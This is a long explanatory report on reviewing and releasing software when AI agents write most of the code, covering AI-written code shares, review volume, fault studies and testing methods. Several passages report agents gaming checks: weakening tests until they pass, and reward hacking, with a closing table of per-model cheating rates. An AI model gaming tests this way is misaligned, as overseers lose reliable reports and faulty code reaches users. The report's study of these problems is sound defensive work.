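# Reviewing and releasing code when AI agents write most of it

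## How code reaches production and how much of it AI now writes

In code review, someone other than the author checks a change to a program before it takes effect. Many software companies require this, along with automatic tests, before they release code. For decades reviewers could keep up because people wrote code about as fast as others could read it. Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write, run and edit code over many steps with little human input. At the companies that use them most, agents now write most of the code that goes into production, the live service that customers use, and the staff cannot read all of it.

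### From a request to a running service

Suppose an online shop rejects discount codes whenever a customer types a space after the code. An engineer describes the fault to a coding agent. The agent searches the codebase, finds the function that compares the customer's entry with the list of valid codes, and adds a line that strips out spaces first. It also writes a test, a short program that enters a discount code with a trailing space and checks that the shop accepts it. It runs the test on its own copy of the codebase and keeps editing until the test passes. The engineer may not have typed a line. This is an agent-authored change, even if it is submitted under the engineer's account.

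The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed code change to be checked before it joins the engineers' shared codebase. The pull request includes a description and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Here the diff might be a dozen lines long, mostly the test. A reviewer usually sees little besides the diff, although the effect of those lines depends on the rest of the codebase, which may contain millions more.

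Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic build and tests that run on each change. CI would catch the agent's new line if it broke something an earlier engineer had written a test for.

Next a person reads the diff, asks questions, and either requests changes or approves it. Any colleague can approve changes to much of the code, but the checkout page probably has a code owner, a person or team whose approval the company requires for changes to it. The platform that hosts the code enforces these conditions through branch protection, a set of rules that block a merge until the change meets requirements such as having an approval and passing tests. The merge adds the change to the shared codebase, and everyone else's work then builds on it.

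Customers still have the old version at this point. A cautious company starts with a canary release, sending the new version to a small share of users and watching for faults. Monitoring software tracks error rates, response times and, for an online shop, completed orders. If orders fall, the engineers do a rollback, which returns the running service to an earlier version. They can then revert the change, which removes it from the codebase as well. A company's revert rate is the share of merged changes that it later reverts.

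### What review was for

The obvious purpose of review is to find defects. Suppose the shop's gift cards pass through the same function as its discount codes, and some old gift-card codes contain a space in the middle. The new line would make those cards unusable. The diff does not show the connection and no test covers it, but a colleague who once worked on gift cards might remember it.

Review also spreads knowledge. Once a second person has read and questioned a change, at least two people understand that part of the program, which matters if it fails while the author is away. New engineers learn a codebase largely by having their changes corrected and by reading other people's.

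The last purpose is to control who changes what. Separation of duties requires someone other than the author to approve each change, so a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen password needs a second person's approval. Auditors care about this control even when the code has no defects.

One careful reading by a colleague served all of these purposes at once, though none of them perfectly, so companies seldom had to distinguish between them. Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, points out in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that security bugs regularly ship across the industry despite human review. He was defending the company's move towards automated review, but few engineers would dispute the point. Changes written by agents make the knowledge problem worse, because if the engineer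 who asked for a change never read the code, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it.

### How much of the code AI writes

The companies that publish the highest shares of AI-written code also sell the AI that writes it, so a high number helps advertise their products. Even when a company reports honestly, its number depends heavily on what it counts.

Anthropic has defined its figure most carefully. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company calls it conservative because the attribution system has gaps and because other automatic tools, not people, generated some of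 the remaining lines.

A rough calculation supports that. Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of those lines did not come from Claude, that fifth would be 1.6 times the engineer's daily total in 2024. Engineers who have handed most of their coding to agents are unlikely to be typing more than before, so a good part of the unattributed fifth is probably not hand-written.

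Clinton likewise puts Claude's share of merged code at about 80%. Healso says that an internal version of Claude Tag, another of the company's AI products, now does more than half of all merging, while engineers set the intent and are responsible for final approval. The May figure predates most of the growth in Anthropic's merges, so the share now could well be higher.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a statement on 22 April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives the earlier shares as 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025. Pichai was describing code that AI generates and engineers then approve, so the figure seems to exclude drafts that nobody kept. "New code" could still mean lines, characters or whole changes.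 The figure also does not distinguish lines that an agent wrote alone from suggestions that an engineer accepted, although Pichai called the company's way of working "truly agentic", as quoted in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

The only figure for OpenAI is less precise. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in April 2026 that the company's models were authoring or co-authoring a share of code similar to Anthropic's 80%. "Co-authoring" is a broad term that would cover a function an engineer designed, half wrote and then asked a model to finish.

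Figures for the wider industry are much lower. Sonar, which sells tools that check code for faults, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025, EconoTimes reports. That is about half of Anthropic's figure, even though Sonar's definition is broader and includes code that AI only helped with. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the survey covers 2025, and Google's own share was at or below 50% for most of that year. The rest could be due to slower adoption outside the AI companies or to respondents estimating from memory. Nobody has directly measured the share across the industry.

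### One company, three percentages

A dispute over Anthropic's earlier numbers shows how much the result can depend on the definition. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About half a year later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams" when Benioff asked again. News articles reported the first answer.

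*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputed the claim. Redwood believed that a minority of teams had reached about 90% of merged lines, but that the average across the company was more like 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all useful code, even scripts run once and thrown away. Redwood had no access to Anthropic's repositories and relied on public statements and private conversations with employees, so its 50% figure is an informed guess. Anthropic drew the same distinction when it published its 80% figure the following year. It explained in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covered only lines merged to production.

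For anyone planning review, merged lines are the better count. A throwaway script never reaches a reviewer.

Redwood Research also argued that even a true 90% would mean less than it seems to. AI makes low-value code easy to produce, so its share of code can rise sharply while useful output rises only a little. Redwood guessed that engineers at that level would be less than twice as productive. One reader objected that merged code has to meet a standard, so a gain that small would imply that quality had collapsed. Both could be right. Anthropic describes staff using Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened, such as exploratory tools and long-deferred cleanup. Code like that can be sound and still have little value, and it takes as long to review as more valuable code.

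Later evidence on speed is mixed. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the findings. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Google's model safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company, where AI writes a similar share of the code.

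A high share of AI-written code also doesn't mean that agents work alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and fail three quarters of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. An engineer who steps in to help an agent halfway through a task will still merge mostly AI-written lines.

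### How many changes there are to read

A reviewer's workload depends more on the number and size of changes than on the percentage that AI wrote. Anthropic averaged around 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and, "as of September", merged over 30,000 a day. These figures come from *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's October account of why it replaced Git, the standard software for storing and merging code.

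The 30,000 figure looks like a peak day, whereas the May figure is an average, so growth between typical days is nearer sevenfold than twelvefold. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduces the company's chart, which shows merges per weekday rising from around 1,000 in January to more than 10,000 by mid-August and about 17,000 in early September. The highest bar is 30,401, on 9 September. The unit also changed over the summer, when Anthropic moved from pull requests to the "change requests" of a new in-house review tool. If engineers and agents now split their work into smaller pieces, that explains part of the rise. Even allowing for both, the increase is very large for four months.

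Having people review 30,000 changes a day at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or the full eight-hour workdays of 625 people. Ten minutes is enough for a small diff but far too little for a large one.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Merges a day | Hours of review a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January weekday | about 1,000 | 167 | 21 |
| May average | about 2,500 | 417 | 52 |
| Early September weekday | about 17,000 | 2,833 | 354 |
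| Peak day, 9 September | about 30,000 | 5,000 | 625 |

The last column optimistically assumes that each reviewer judges 48 changes a day without a break, and judges the last as carefully as the first. Under that sort of pressure, people drift into rubber-stamp approval, where they approve changes without inspecting them enough to find a fault.

Few companies are anywhere near these volumes. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live services, set out to double its engineers' productivity in a year with AI, and the title of its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* gives the result. Reading seventy pull requests at ten minutes each takes just under twelve hours. A team can share that work, so a company of that size can still have a person read everything if it is willing to put in the time. But volume is rising well beyond the AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, recorded roughly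 one billion commits (saved sets of edits, one or more of which make up a pull request) in 2025. Anthropic notes that by mid-2026 GitHub was recording 275 million a week, about fourteen times the 2025 rate.

Machines have handled the extra load more easily than people have. Anthropic's CI checks out the codebase about 25 million times a day, and a team of seven built the new storage and review systems and completed the move in five months. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* that, according to the company, the bottleneck then moved to builds and tests. Adding servers can relieve that bottleneck.

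They cannot give a person more hours to read, so teams have to decide what can replace a full human reading, and for which changes. Anthropic has agents review each pull request and sorts its code into risk tiers based on the harm a change could do. The tier determines how much checking a change gets, and human review is reserved for regulated or truly critical code. Any substitute for a full human reading has to find the gift-card bug, ensure that somebody still understands the checkout page, and stop one person or one compromised agent from changing that page alone.

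## What goes wrong in AI-written code

An engineer could have made the gift-card bug as easily as an agent. *Our new report* (2025), from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared AI-assisted and human-written changes. It found no category of fault unique to AI, but AI made most kinds of mistake more often. Other researchers have since found little difference, or a difference in AI's favour. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study counted.

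### Faults that pass the tests

Suppose the shop asks an agent for a page where customers can look up an order. The agent might write this:

```python
def show_order(request, order_id):
    require_login(request)
    order = db.find_order(order_id)
    return render("order.html", order)
```

The function checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the order belongs to that visitor. Any customer can change the order number in the web address and read a stranger's name, address and purchases. The missing permission check is two lines long:

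```python
    if order.customer_id != request.user.id:
        return not_found()
```

A test that logs in as a customer and opens that customer's own order passes with or without those lines. A reviewer can easily miss the fault because lines that were never written don't appear in a diff. Security engineers call this fault an insecure object reference, and CodeRabbit lists it and careless password handling as the most prominent security problems in the AI-assisted changes.

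A misread requirement is harder still to see in the code. Say the shop's rule is that orders over £50 ship free, and the managers mean £50 after discounts:

```python
def shipping_cost(basket):
    if basket.subtotal > 50:   # total before discounts
        return 0
    return 4.95
```

An agent may misread a business rule. For example, managers may want free shipping to depend on the price after discounts, but the agent's code checks the price before discounts. A customer with a £60 basket and a 20% discount pays £48 and gets free shipping when they should be charged for it. If the same agent writes the test, it will probably test its own reading of the rule, so only someone who knows what the managers meant can catch the mistake. Some agents also cheat by weakening a test until it passes.

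Agents also make mistakes with dependencies, the packages of other people's code that most programs rely on. A model sometimes invents a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Usually the build fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker can publish a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent, and then the build succeeds. An agent can also choose an old version of a real package with known security holes. Either mistake appears in the diff as a single line in a list of dependencies.

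Duplicated logic does no harm at first but can make later bug fixes incomplete. For example, an agent that fails to find the shop's existing function for cleaning up discount codes may write a second one. If an engineer fixes a bug in only one copy months later, customers whose orders go through the other copy will still run into it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) calls a duplicated helper function "a future bug surface".

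Finally, an agent may change more than the task requires. An agent asked to strip a trailing space might also rename the function, tidy the code around it and upgrade a library. Each edit may be reasonable, but the reviewer has 400 lines to read instead of a dozen. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports that the average pull request touched 59.7% more files once teams had adopted AI heavily. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, suggests that agents may be going beyond their tasks, but that they may also be updating related files that a person would have forgotten.

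### Security tests in the laboratory

The best-known number about AI-written code comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws. In 2025 the company gave more than 100 models a set of 80 programming tasks, and the models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025).

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) uses five tasks for each combination of four languages and four kinds of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function that has a comment describing what it should do. Every task has both a safe and an unsafe solution, and the prompts do not mention security. Veracode then checks the answers with its own static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it.

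The result has hardly changed. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% across all the models it has tracked, so 44% of answers contained a flaw. Of the 11 models in the new edition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode tested the models without an agent's tools, and nobody reviewed the code.

The average conceals a sharp split between kinds of flaw, which Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) breaks down:

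| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break the encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | Slip commands into a database query | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another user's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | Forge entries in the program's log | 12% |

If the 80 tasks are still spread evenly, cross-site scripting and log injection account for about 85% of all the failures. Both depend on where the user's input came from and where it goes next. An isolated function doesn't show whether another part of the program cleans the input first, or whether the logging software neutralises forged entries, so neither the model nor the static analyser can determine this. A flagged answer is therefore a weakness that could be exploitable in some programs, not a demonstrated break-in. Models nearly always failed at two kinds of task and mostly succeeded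 at two others, so "45% of AI code is insecure" is a poor summary of the test.

Engineers now mostly use agents, which can read the surrounding code and run what they write. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests six frontier agents on 450 tasks, made by posing each of 150 real vulnerabilities at the scale of a function, a file and a whole repository. As in Veracode's test, the instructions describe only what the code must do. The grading is stricter than Veracode's because the code is run against separate tests for function and security, which had been checked on both the vulnerable and the repaired versions of the original code. The agents' code usually worked but was rarely secure.

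A failed security test is much better evidence of a real flaw than an analyser's warning. But every task in the benchmark comes from a place where developers had already made a mistake, so the failure rate is not a good estimate for ordinary code, most of which has no such pitfall.

The security of existing code also affects how well agents do. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compares the same agents working beside secure and insecure code. It includes some of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks in C and C++. An agent succeeded if the project built and a known attack no longer triggered the flaw. All five agents did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. Agents working in a company's old codebase are therefore likely to repeat the bad practices already in it.

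In the same experiments, a generic instruction to follow security best practices made the output of all three agents tested (GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) substantially more secure on web-server tasks with no neighbouring code. The agents can evidently write more secure code than they do by default. Veracode and *Last Secure Code Benchmark* both leave out such an instruction, so their results probably understate how secure the code would be if a company always included one.

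Models have also improved somewhat without the instruction. In Veracode's spring tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning passed 70–72% of tasks, compared with an average of about 55%. In the summer edition, models that reason before answering averaged 56% and the others 51%. But GPT-5.5 scored 68%, no better than its predecessors, so this looks like a one-time improvement rather than a steady one.

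### Faults in real pull requests

CodeRabbit's study covered 470 open-source pull requests, of which 320 showed signs of AI co-authorship and 150 did not. The AI-assisted pull requests averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 in the others. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI-assisted pull requests, gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

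Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that automated tools flagged the issues, so an "issue" could be anything from a leaked password to a confusing name. The count does not show how many were exploitable or would have affected users. CodeRabbit did not separate the results by model, and the models in December 2025 were several generations behind today's. The company also acknowledges that it could not confirm who wrote each change. Some of the 150 "human" pull requests may contain unlabelled AI code, which would make the true gap larger than the reported one.

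Academic studies of agents' pull requests find the same kinds of flaws, but few of them. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) searched more than 33,000 pull requests and found 675 that dealt with security. Even these introduced recurring weaknesses, including text-matching patterns slow enough to tie up a server, injection flaws, and path traversal, where a crafted file name lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

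*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examines agents' pull requests that drew no comments. Of these, 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities in the project, though a change that fixes one flaw and adds another also counts as no net change. The study also found that a pull request's effect on security made no difference to its chances of acceptance, so nobody seems to have been screening these changes for security.

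Scans of whole files give a figure in between. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. Python did worst of the languages they scanned but best in Veracode's tests, where its pass rate was 63%, compared with 30% for Java. Reversals like this probably reflect the choice of tasks and scanner more than the models.

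Agents have introduced ordinary bugs about as often as people have. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared how often 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects had introduced a bug. The agents' rates were comparable or lower, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The data end in November 2025, so this result concerns older models.

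Revert rates suggest the same. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, finds that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, 32% less often than human commits, which implies a human rate of about 1.6%. Companies such as Intercom, which makes customer-service software, also cite low revert rates for agents' changes. The census also finds that when a person fixed a bug in a file, each of the three agents examined had made the previous change to that file less often than chance would predict.

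Both measures can miss faults, so they are less reassuring than they sound. A change is reverted only if someone notices the fault and chooses to undo the change rather than patch it, and a missing permission check can go unnoticed for years. The bug-fix test counts only fixes made by people, so it leaves out any mistake that an engineer asks the agent to repair itself, as many now would.

### Bugs and incidents across whole companies

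Faros has the largest set of company data, covering 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over the two years to March 2026. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Bugs per developer rose 54%, bugs per pull request rose 28.7% and monthly incidents rose 57.9%. The most widely repeated figure was the 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request.

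The 242.7% rise in incidents per merge does not fit with the other figures. Faros also reports that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. If monthly incidents rose 57.9% while merges rose 16.2%, incidents per merge should have risen by about 36%. For them to rise 242.7%, merges would have had to fall by more than half. Faros may have drawn the figures from different sets of companies, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents may have pulled up the average. The bug figures are safer to use because they roughly agree with each other.

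Faros takes the incident ratio to mean that each merged change has become more than three times as likely to cause an incident. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) objects that nobody traced the incidents to particular changes, and that teams adopting AI quickly may also have been under more pressure to deliver. The number of pull requests merged without any review also rose 31.3% over the same period, so some of the extra bugs may be ones that reviewers would previously have caught. The data are also weak evidence about agents working alone, which opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. Changes that agents wrote but engineers submitted under their own accounts aren't counted separately.

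Surveys by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, have linked AI adoption to lower stability, meaning that releases fail and need repair more often. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) reports that DORA's 2024 survey linked each 25% increase in AI adoption to an estimated 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025, associated AI with higher throughput, but "often at the cost of stability", as Harvey (2025) puts it in *DORA 2025*. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams under pressure pursue speed first and stability second.

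DORA and Faros disagree about which teams AI harms. DORA concluded that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, so well-run organisations benefit and struggling ones get worse. Faros found the same deterioration in teams with strong engineering practices. It argues that surveys miss this because developers feel productive long before incidents occur. That may be true, but DORA's survey respondents did report the loss of stability.

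The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) says that a more recent DORA document, on the return on investment from AI, reports incidents per pull request up 242% and monthly incidents up nearly 60%. These figures match Faros's too closely for coincidence, so DORA and Faros should count as one source here. The DORA document's own financial model assumes a much milder effect, a rise in the share of changes that fail from 5% to 6%.

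By August 2026, success rates on the main branch, the shared version of the code, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures there sooner, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026). The newsletter belongs to CircleCI, which sells continuous integration (CI) and analysed more than 22 million CI workflows from that month. CI would not catch the free-shipping mistake, so this is evidence of fewer broken builds but not necessarily of fewer bugs. Surveys about production are less encouraging. In one covered by *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), four in five organisations blamed AI code for outages, though that means little without a count of the outages that human code caused.

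### Why the results conflict

Hardly any two of these studies measure the same thing.

| Source | Code examined | Human review | What counts as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Single functions from raw models | None | Static analyser's warning | 44% of tasks |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Agents' code where a flaw once occurred | None | Failed security test | Rarely secure |
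| CodeRabbit | Open-source pull requests | Not considered | Flagged issue of any kind | 1.7 times as many with AI |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged agent pull requests | Varies by project | Bug traced to the change | Comparable to people or lower |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Public commits by Claude Code | Varies by project | Revert | 32% below people |
| Faros AI | All changes by teams using AI | Varies, and falling | Reported bug | 28.7% more per pull request |

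Counting problems per changed line instead of per pull request can alone reverse a result. Faros found that the size of pull requests grew by 51.3% in lines changed while bugs per pull request grew by 28.7%, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%. Faros says it intends to examine whether size explains the increase in bugs per pull request. If the AI-assisted pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were larger by the same proportion, the ratio of 1.7 would shrink to about 1.1 per line.

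Counting faults per line is also biased, because an agent that writes twice as many lines for the same feature, with the same number of faults, has half the fault rate. Faults per finished task would be a fairer measure than either.

The tasks also differ. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers gave agents mostly repetitive, well-structured work. A comparable bug rate on easier work could mean that the agents are worse. Veracode and *Last Secure Code Benchmark* instead overstate how often AI-written code fails, because each of their tasks contains an opportunity to fail.

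Developers who use AI heavily also differ from those who don't. Osmani cites figures from the analytics company GitClear showing that daily AI users produced around four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they themselves had a year earlier. Most of the gap must therefore have existed already. A study comparing the two groups' bugs would likewise have trouble separating the effect of AI from existing differences between the developers.

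These measures also differ in whether the code had been through review. Laboratory tests measure what a model produces, while revert rates and bug counts cover what was left after people and CI had rejected the worst. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much review and CI remove. Developers rejected 3,620 of the 9,799 human-reviewed agent pull requests in its dataset. The researchers inspected a sample of the rejections and found clear agent failures in 35.7%, which would be about 13% of all the pull requests. Another third had no visible reason, so the true share could be higher.

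This matters to a company that wants to cut back on review, because a low revert rate shows only that agents and reviewers together produce acceptable code. The rate may not hold once the reviewers stop looking.

Veracode, CodeRabbit and Faros sell products that are worth more if AI code is bad, while companies that sell agents or have invested heavily in them benefit from low revert rates. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they affect which ones the companies emphasize. Faros put its tripled incident ratio in the executive summary and reported the 57.9% rise in monthly incidents later. The academic studies don't have this commercial interest, but they are dated, because developers have moved on to newer models by the time researchers have collected and analysed a year of pull requests.

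Even on the most favourable result, companies have more faults to deal with. A company that merged 1,000 human-written changes a day and reverted 1.6% of them would undo 16. If it merged 17,000 agent-authored changes a day, about Anthropic's level in early September, and reverted 1.1%, it would undo 187.

### A comparison that would settle it

Researchers already have some of the methods needed to measure problems in AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) runs static analysis immediately before and after each AI-authored commit in over 6,000 repositories to separate new problems from existing ones. It then tracks whether anyone fixes the new ones. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) pairs likely AI-generated code with similar human-written code, but pairing cannot fully correct for developers choosing which tasks to give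 to AI.

A randomised trial could compare faults in AI-written and human-written code. A company would randomly assign tasks from its backlog to either an engineer working without AI or a current agent given the company's usual security instructions. Before review, testers who did not know who wrote each change would examine it and try to exploit any security flaws in the running product. The company would then review and release all the changes in the same way, follow them for about six months, and count confirmed faults per finished task, weighted by the harm they did.

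Such a trial would have to be large, because reliably telling a 5% failure rate from a 6% one takes about 8,000 changes in each group. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 pairs, so they could easily have missed a difference of that size. Agents at the busiest companies could write their 8,000 changes within a day, so most of the effort would go into the 8,000 written by hand. Faults are more common before review than after it, so a smaller trial could at least measure the faults present before review.

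Counting faults before review is also more useful than counting them afterward for deciding what to check. If agents' changes had no more faults than engineers' before review, a company could set the level of review by risk alone. If the counts matched only after review, the company would know that its reviewers were catching the extra faults in agents' changes, and roughly how many faults would get through without them.

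## Testing and proving code before anyone reviews it

An agent has usually run its tests many times before it opens a pull request, and the reviewer sees that they passed. Each passing test shows that the code gave the expected result for one particular input. It is no evidence about other inputs, or about whether the expected result was right.

Agents write a lot of unit tests, which check one function on its own, but some bugs appear only in integration tests, which run several parts of the program together. An integration test that redeemed an old gift card would have revealed the gift-card bug, which a unit test of the line that strips spaces from discount codes would have missed. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that AI-written code is especially likely to pass unit tests and then fail integration tests, though it gives no figures.

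### One misreading, written twice

Take the shop's free-shipping rule again. Suppose the engineer passed on only the words "orders over £50 ship free", without mentioning discounts. Along with the function that checks the price before discounts, the agent writes this test:

```python
def test_shipping():
    assert shipping_cost(Basket(subtotal=60, discount=12)) == 0
    assert shipping_cost(Basket(subtotal=40, discount=0)) == 4.95
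```

Both checks pass, and they run every line of the function, so a coverage report shows 100%. But the first check expects free shipping for a customer who pays £48 after a discount, and that customer should be paying for shipping. The test could catch a slip in the code, but not a misunderstanding of the shipping rule that is in both the code and the test.

Worse, the test now makes the mistake harder to fix. If an engineer corrects the function later, the test will fail, and the engineer or another agent may conclude that the correction broke something and undo it.

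### Tests that don't share the agent's mistake

The obvious remedy is to have someone else write the tests from the specification, without looking at the agent's code. A colleague who knew what the managers meant would include the £48 order and expect a shipping charge. A second agent is cheaper, but if it gets the same five words it may well misread them the same way, particularly if it runs on the same model. It needs information that the first agent lacked, such as a list of sample orders from the managers showing what each should cost.

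Some teams also hide the tests from the agent, because an agent that can read a test can write code that passes it and does little else. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to servers, relies heavily on hidden tests. Its agents work towards end-to-end scenarios that the company often keeps outside the codebase. People neither write nor review the code in its "software factory", so no reviewer can catch a requirement that is missing from the scenarios.

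Hidden tests become less effective with repeated use, because an agent learns a little about a test each time it is told that it failed and tries again. A team therefore has to limit the attempts or keep writing new tests. Hidden tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found this problem in coding benchmarks that borrow tests from open-source pull requests. The original developers wrote those tests to check one specific change, so a correct solution that works differently can fail. A hidden test for the shop should check what the customer pays and let the agent decide how to calculate it.

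O'Reilly's article recommends that engineers write the tests for AI-assisted code themselves, especially for edge cases, partly because an engineer who can't write the test probably doesn't understand the code well enough to ship it. That is good advice for the checkout page, but with thousands of changes a day, there would be too few people to write the tests, just as there are too few to read the code now.

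Property-based tests let an engineer check many inputs by writing one rule, rather than listing examples. The rule should hold for every input, and a testing framework generates inputs and searches for one that breaks it. Suppose the rule is that two customers who pay the same for their goods must pay the same for shipping. The framework generates pairs of baskets with equal prices after discounts, and soon finds that a £60 basket with £12 off ships free while an undiscounted £48 basket does not. A vaguer rule, such as "adding an item never raises the shipping charge", would miss the mistake because it holds for both the right function and the wrong one.

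Agents can also propose the rules. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers properties of Python functions from their code and documentation, then looks for counterexamples. Properties inferred from the shipping function alone would repeat the misreading in its code. The documentation can correct that, unless the agent that wrote the function also wrote the documentation.

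### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how sensitive a set of tests is to mistakes. A tool makes small deliberate errors in the code, called mutants, and runs the tests against each one. If the tests still pass, they have missed the error. Here are five mutants of the shipping function:

| Change to the function | Agent's two checks | With checks at £50 and £50.01 added |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | Caught | Caught |
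| `>` becomes `>=` | Missed | Caught |
| `50` becomes `51` | Missed | Caught |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Caught | Caught |
| `4.95` becomes `5.95` | Caught | Caught |

The agent's checks catch three of the five mutants, a mutation score of 60%. Neither check uses an amount near £50, so the threshold could move slightly without either one failing. Adding checks for an undiscounted basket of exactly £50, which should be charged for shipping, and another of £50.01, which should ship free, raises the score to 100%.

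The agent's test can get a perfect mutation score and still not catch the misreading. The correct function differs only slightly from the agent's function, so it would fail the test like any other mutant.

Mutation testing is useful for finding tests that check too little, including tests that an agent has weakened to make a build pass. It takes extra computing time because the tests must run again for each mutant. A large change can produce hundreds of mutants, so it makes sense to mutate only the lines the change touches.

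### Security scans and real orders

Static security scanning takes less work because it doesn't run the code. The scanner looks for known dangerous patterns, such as text from a web form going straight into a database query, and many scanners also check dependencies against lists of packages with known vulnerabilities. People outside the project wrote the scanner's rules, so those rules don't depend on how the agent interpreted the task. But they also don't cover the shop's own rules, such as which customer may see which order, so a general scanner would probably not catch the missing permission check on the order page. It also raises false alarms when the danger depends on code elsewhere, as with the log-injection flaws in Veracode's tests.

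Running code on real data can expose a misread business rule even if nobody thought to write a test for it. Suppose an engineer runs the new shipping function on last month's 10,000 orders and finds that 3,000 would have shipped free. If the engineer sorts those 3,000 by the amount the customer paid, lowest first, anyone who knows the rule will see that the orders under £50 shouldn't have shipped free. Before the run, the engineer should remove names and addresses from the data and disconnect the test copy from the payment and email systems so that nobody is charged again.

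### Agents that cheat

An honest agent can misread a rule. Some agents also find ways to pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in its cheating test and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Six of the rates were:

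| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

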